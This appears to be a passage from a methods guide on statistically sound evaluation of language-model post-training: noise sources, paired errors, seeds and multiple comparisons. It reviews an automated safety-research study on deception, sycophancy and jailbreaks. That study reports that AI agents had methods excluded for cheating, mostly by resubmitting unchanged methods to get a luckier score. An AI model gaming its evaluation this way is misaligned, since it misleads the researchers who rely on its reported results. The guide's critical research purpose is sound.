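A second reason to include general ability in the table is that a method could score better on a safety benchmark merely by making the model more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general capability. A useful control is a training run on equally good data that contains nothing about safety.

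A recent study on automated safety research reports several of these measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small open model. For each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

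$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that makes no progress on one of them gets zero overall, which discourages agents from improving on one benchmark at the expense of another. The best methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks that the agents never saw.

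The study disqualified a method only if, on a test of knowledge, maths or instruction-following, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. The instruction-following test, IFEval, had only 200 prompts, so a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated in its results that the reported methods preserve general capability. The later version says "largely preserves", which fits the evidence better, although a ten-point fall in instruction-following is still substantial. Readers can see a fall of that size in a table of scores but not in a pass or fail verdict.

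The three ability tests don't measure needless refusals. According to the agents' instructions, a model couldn't raise its safety score by refusing or hedging. In separate experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues added a more direct safeguard by rejecting methods that made models refuse more harmless requests.

One of the human proposals that the study reproduces cites earlier work in which an honesty system prompt alone improved honesty under pressure by 9 to 12 points. A comparison with the untrained model can't show how much a trained method adds to such a prompt.

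The study's other baseline was human ideas. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours developing a method for the same benchmarks. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing any results and couldn't revise it, while the agents read their scores and tried again. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck. If 150 equally good methods differed only by normally distributed noise, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per problem, it would be about 1.0 above. Of 39 methods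 the study excluded for cheating, 26 were methods that agents had resubmitted unchanged in the hope of a luckier score.

The comparison supports the narrower claim that agents can cheaply find methods worth a closer look. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a researcher's. Showing that agents are better at this research would require giving people the same feedback and a similar number of attempts, then testing both sides' chosen methods again on new data.

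In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report that their automated safety-training agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak more than non-adaptive baselines did. If an agent can adjust the training after seeing how the model fails, the fixed recipe it is compared with should at least get a search over its settings. Otherwise the agent's advantage may come as much from having more attempts as from better ideas.

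## How large must a difference be, and how should it be reported?

A lead over a well-built, well-tuned baseline can still be luck, because scores vary with the choice of test questions, the answers sampled from the models and the training run. A lead no larger than this variation is weak evidence that the method is better.

### Three sources of noise

- Question noise arises because a test has a limited number of questions, and another equally good set might have suited the model better or worse.
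- Answer noise arises because a model samples its answers, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.
- Training noise arises because the same recipe produces a slightly different model each time the seed changes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to separate question noise from answer noise. With a further term for training noise, the variance of a method's average score is roughly

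$$\frac{V_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{nKT} + \frac{V_{\text{training}}}{T}$$

for $n$ questions, $K$ answers to each question and $T$ training runs. Repeating the evaluation raises $K$, so it reduces only answer noise. More questions reduce both question and answer noise. Training noise shrinks only with more training runs.

When a single trained model gives one answer to each of $n$ questions, question and answer noise together produce a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy. This is 8.4 points at 30% accuracy on 30 AIME questions and 1.8 points at 80% accuracy on 500 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an AIME score of 30% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 14% to 46%.

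Results from Hochlehnert and colleagues show how this error divides into answer noise and question noise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten evaluation runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The weights and questions never changed, so this spread is answer noise. The formula gives a total error of 8.3 points at that accuracy. Because the two errors combine by adding their squares, this leaves about 6.7 points for question noise. Averaging ten runs cuts answer noise from 4.8 points to 1.5, but the total falls only from 8.3 to 6.9.

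Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs on tests this small. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 runs, but none in their main results exceeds 9.0. The 15-point figure may instead be the gap between the best and worst runs. With 20 runs, that gap averages 3.7 standard deviations, so a 15-point gap would mean a standard deviation of about 4.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove answer noise with less compute. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance per question is then 1/12 from question noise and 1/6 from answer noise. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes answer noise but triples question noise to 1/4. The total variance is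 unchanged, and averaging repeated answers to the same question can no longer reduce it.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for another, so much of the question noise cancels when researchers compare two models question by question. Suppose model A gets 407 of 500 questions right (81.4%) and model B gets 392 right (78.4%). They disagree on 75 questions, of which A alone gets 45 right and B alone gets 30 right. If $d$ is the share of questions on which they disagree and $g$ is the gap between their scores, the paired standard error is

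$$\sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.03^2}{500}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

Treating the two scores as coming from separate tests would give a standard error of 2.5 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points with pairing and from −2.0 to 8.0 without it. Both include zero, so the lead is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the paired standard error of a difference was about as large as the standard error of one model's score. When a paper has no error bars, readers can therefore calculate $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions and be sceptical of any lead smaller than twice that.

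Sampling several answers to each question helps more in a paired comparison than in an unpaired one, because pairing leaves less noise from the questions. Wang illustrates this with two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Analysis | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
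| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

The benefit can be even larger when both models come from the same starting checkpoint, as they usually do in post-training research. Wang compared two such training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, and found that question noise was about a sixth as large as answer noise. One run's lead over the other grew from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5 when Wang averaged each model's results over five successive checkpoints. These findings come from tests with right and wrong answers and may not apply to win rates.

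### When the usual error bars are too narrow

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many tests include several questions about one text or several versions of one problem. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same effect on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school maths problems from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

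A standard formula shows why. If each source supplies $m$ questions whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates are worth only about 13. Researchers who generate test problems with a program should therefore report how many distinct templates it used. Generating more variants from the same templates adds little.

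Small tests also need a different kind of interval. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. For a model that answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

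$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It gives 84% to 100% for the perfect score, and 17% to 48% for a model that solves nine of 30 AIME problems.

### Repeating the training run

Researchers who claim that one method is better than another need to know how much results vary between training runs. With enough test questions, even two runs of the same recipe can show a statistically significant difference, because one of them may have trained badly. This variation doesn't matter to someone choosing between two models they can download.

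*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gives an example of a ranking that depends on the seed. It compares GRPO with a new variant, Cue-GRPO, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both, using three seeds, and testing the models on AIME problems.

| Seed | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, Cue-GRPO | pass@256, GRPO | pass@256, Cue-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
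| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 44.4% | 46.7% |

Cue-GRPO was a point better at pass@1 with seed 42, which the main experiment used, but GRPO was ahead with the other two seeds. Cue-GRPO's advantage at pass@256 appeared with every seed and averaged 3.4 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 6.0.

No single threshold for training noise works for every experiment. Three GRPO runs in *WinDOM* (2026), which trained models to find items on a computer screen, differed by at most 0.9 points on any test. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three runs of one recipe, a larger difference than any tested change to the data or recipe produced.

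A few runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the observed one. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two sets of SFT data before reinforcement learning and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points over three seeds each. Even that difference could be due to chance, so it would be risky to conclude that one dataset makes training more stable.

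Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the noise, much as using the same questions does. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model using the same three seeds. Across seeds, the standard deviation was 0.46 points for GRPO's scores and 0.60 for VEPO's, but VEPO's lead was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 2.6. With so few runs, the close agreement could be a coincidence, but sharing seeds requires no extra runs.

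Repeated runs are useful only if the seed changes the training. In oxRL, the framework Li built to compare post-training methods, it often didn't. PyTorch's tool for dividing data among GPUs has its own seed, which is zero by default, and oxRL never changed it. Most of the SFT and preference runs therefore used the same data order whatever their seed. They also started from the same weights, so repeating a run with a different seed produced an identical model. DPO, for example, scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K with all three seeds.

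A standard deviation of exactly zero should have been a warning of the bug. After fixing it, Li retrained five methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, and SimPO scored 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%, down from 43.4%. For both methods, the original score was higher than all three new ones, but the order of the five methods stayed the same.

Papers should therefore state what the seed controls. *DAGent* (2026) specifies that its seeds changed both the order of the data and the initial LoRA weights. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some of its repeated runs shared a model from earlier training stages, so those runs don't show how much the results would vary if the whole procedure were repeated.

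### Testing many methods at once

At a 5% significance level, a comparison between two equally good methods produces a false positive 5% of the time. If a study compares 19 methods with DPO and none of them really differs from it, the chance of at least one false positive is about $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. In Li's study, ORPO's lead over DPO was not significant after this correction.

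Bonferroni is a strict correction. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but relaxes the threshold slightly after each significant result. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of getting any. Under both Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, the only significant result among Li's comparisons is that SimPO did worse than DPO.

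Testing on many benchmarks creates the same problem. A paper that compares three methods on six benchmarks has 18 chances to find a lead that is due to luck. Choosing one main benchmark, or one average, before seeing the results avoids most of this problem. The other results can still suggest what to test next.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Suppose model A really is 3 points better than model B in the example with 500 questions. With a standard error of 1.7 points, the experiment has only about a 41% chance of finding a significant lead. A lead must be at least 3.4 points to be significant, so every experiment that detected the difference would exaggerate it.

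Miller gives a formula for planning the number of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a lead of $\delta$ at the 5% level, a test needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. In the example, $V$ is 0.149 and $\delta$ is 0.03, so the test needs about 1,300 questions. Miller's own example uses $V = 1/9$ and arrives at 969. The assumptions behind it actually imply 1/12, which gives about 730, but either figure is well above the size of most maths benchmarks.

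Training noise can be even harder to overcome. In Li's comparison of 20 methods, DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If a rival method varied as much, five runs of each would give 80% power only for differences of about 4.6 points or more, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Detecting a one-point difference with the same power would take about 80 runs of each method.

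A common test of whether two methods are equally good requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely within a margin the researchers chose in advance. If the margin is 2 points and the models disagree on 15% of questions, two truly equal models would need about 3,200 questions for an 80% chance of passing.

When the data can't show which method is better, the interval still shows which differences are plausible. *The Illusion of Diversity* found that VEPO led another method, AEPO, by 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.1. It called VEPO competitive but didn't claim that it was better. *QLPO* (2026), which introduced a method for shortening a model's answers, reported accuracy gains of 0.3 points on one model and 0.4 on another. It noted that these gains were small compared with the variation between seeds, and based its main claim on answer length, which fell by 27%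 and 49%.

### What a results table should contain

The numbers in this table are invented. Every method except the rival starts from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model and trains on the same 20,000 maths problems. The main test has 1,000 problems and the unseen test has 600, with eight answers to each problem. Bold marks the best score and every score not significantly different from it.

| Model | Settings tried | GPU-hours per run | Training runs | Main test | New method's lead (95% interval) | Unseen test |
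|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 6 prompts | – | – | 61.2% | 9.9 (7.9 to 11.9) | 48.0% |
| Continued SFT | 12 | 20 | 5 | 65.0% | 6.1 (4.3 to 7.9) | 50.9% |
| New method with random reward | Same as new method | 95 | 5 | 61.9% | 9.2 (6.9 to 11.5) | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 12 | 90 | 5 | **70.4%** | 0.7 (−0.8 to 2.2) | **54.1%** |
| New method | 12 | 95 | 5 | **71.1%** | – | **54.3%** |
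| Rival method, copied from its own paper | Not stated | Not stated | 1 | 70.8% | Not comparable | – |

The new method clearly works, and it gains more than continued SFT on the same problems. Its reward matters too, since a random reward produces almost no improvement. But the table doesn't show that the method is better than GRPO. A conventional table might bold only the 71.1% and omit the intervals, which would encourage readers to conclude that the method is better.

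Several reporting conventions make a table like this possible:

- Name the exact starting checkpoint, the training data and the source of the training answers. Each can affect a score more than the algorithm does.
- Give the range of settings searched for every method, the compute used and the number of training runs. Readers can then judge whether the baselines had a fair chance.
- Mark copied scores and name their source, since they may not be comparable.
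- Give the interval for each difference. Two models' separate intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison shows a clear difference.
- Put all statistical ties in bold. A single bold number suggests a winner even when the experiment didn't find one.
- Explain how the competitors and benchmarks were chosen. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, warn that authors can select both to favour their own model. They cite a review of machine learning for solving differential equations, in which 60 of 76 papers had understated the performance of the older methods.
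- Release the trained checkpoints and every output, labelled by question and seed, so that other researchers can calculate paired intervals.

Authors also have to state what "±" means in a table, because the number after it could be a standard deviation, a standard error or the half-width of a confidence interval. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of their average is about 0.6 and the 95% interval extends 2.5 points either way. "Standard deviation" is also ambiguous, because there are two formulas for it. Li's figure for the three corrected DPO runs is 0.61, but the more usual formula, which divides by the number of runs minus one, gives 0.75.

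Comparing a difference between averages with the spread of single runs can make a real improvement look like noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues observe that recent gains on AIME 2024 fall within the spread of single runs of the starting checkpoint. But they ran each model ten times, and the averages are far more precise than a single run. DeepScaleR's average was 8.3 points above the starting checkpoint's, and the standard error of that difference, counting only randomness in the sampled answers, was 2.6 points. The gain on these 30 questions is therefore unlikely to be due to lucky sampling, although it might be smaller on other questions.

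### Keeping some benchmarks unseen

Researchers check test scores many times while developing a method and keep the changes that raise them. Some of those changes help only on those tests. The developers of Tülu 3 therefore split their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their choices of data and settings, and an unseen set, which they saved for the final evaluation. The developers of Olmo 3, a more recent open model from the same institute, also held back some benchmarks while designing its base model.

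An unseen test should measure the same skill as the development test, or a lower score will be hard to interpret. It also stops being unseen once researchers change the method because of the result.

Even then, noise can look like overfitting. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that FastCuRL's gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. The model gained 7.6 points on the 2024 contest and 4.7 on the 2025 contest. The 2.9-point difference has a standard error of about 2.9 from answer noise alone, so these results are weak evidence of overfitting. The evidence is stronger for LIMR, which gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025. That difference is almost five standard errors, though question noise would add to the uncertainty because the contests have different problems.

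### What conferences ask for

The machine learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist. According to its section on statistical significance, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for their main claims. They should also state which sources of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. The section has almost the same wording in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024).

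These questions are useful, but a paper can satisfy them without repeated training by reporting an error bar that covers only the test questions. The instructions also let authors answer "no" if they give a reason, such as that computing error bars would take too much compute. ICLR encourages a statement on reproducibility, and ICML encourages authors to submit their code.

The conferences also give authors time to respond to new work. In 2025, NeurIPS treated papers as contemporaneous if they appeared online after 1 March, about two and a half months before its deadline. It would not reject a submission for failing to compare with them, but it still expected authors to discuss them and run comparisons where feasible. ICLR used a period of about four months and excused authors for not knowing about papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

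Such rules are reasonable in a field where new variants of DPO and GRPO appear every month, but they only protect authors from rejection. A paper that omits a better method from two months earlier still can't show that its own method is the best available, so it should give the date of its search for competing methods.

### What a small laboratory can afford

Good comparisons can be cheap on small models. Li's whole study cost about $705 at $3 per GPU-hour. A run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 0.23 GPU-hours for SFT and 2.8 for GRPO.

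At those prices, a laboratory with a new reinforcement learning method could afford a basic set of comparisons:

| Model | Tuning runs | Final runs | Approximate GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint with a good prompt | – | – | Evaluation only |
| SFT on the same problems | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| GRPO | 8 | 5 | 36 |
| New method | 8 | 5 | 36 |
| New method without its main ingredient | – | 5 | 14 |

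Training would take about 90 GPU-hours. Evaluation would add about 11 at the rate in Li's study, bringing the total cost to around $300. This assumes that the new method costs as much per run as GRPO. Li's runs were also short, with sequences of at most 512 tokens. Training a larger model to reason at length would cost far more.

If this is still too expensive, using a smaller model is better than dropping the tuned competitor or the control. Three shared seeds are a reasonable minimum for the final runs. That is too few to detect a small advantage, but it can reveal that the leading method changes from one seed to the next. A laboratory can then train the large model once and present that run as a demonstration, without claiming that the small model's ranking holds at the larger size.

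Measuring training noise early also helps. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* advises researchers to repeat a run with a new seed before starting their ablations, which took one extra training run in that paper. If two runs of the same recipe differ by 5 points, single-run ablations are unlikely to explain a 2-point gain. Researchers could then spend their remaining compute on repeating the comparison their main claim depends on.
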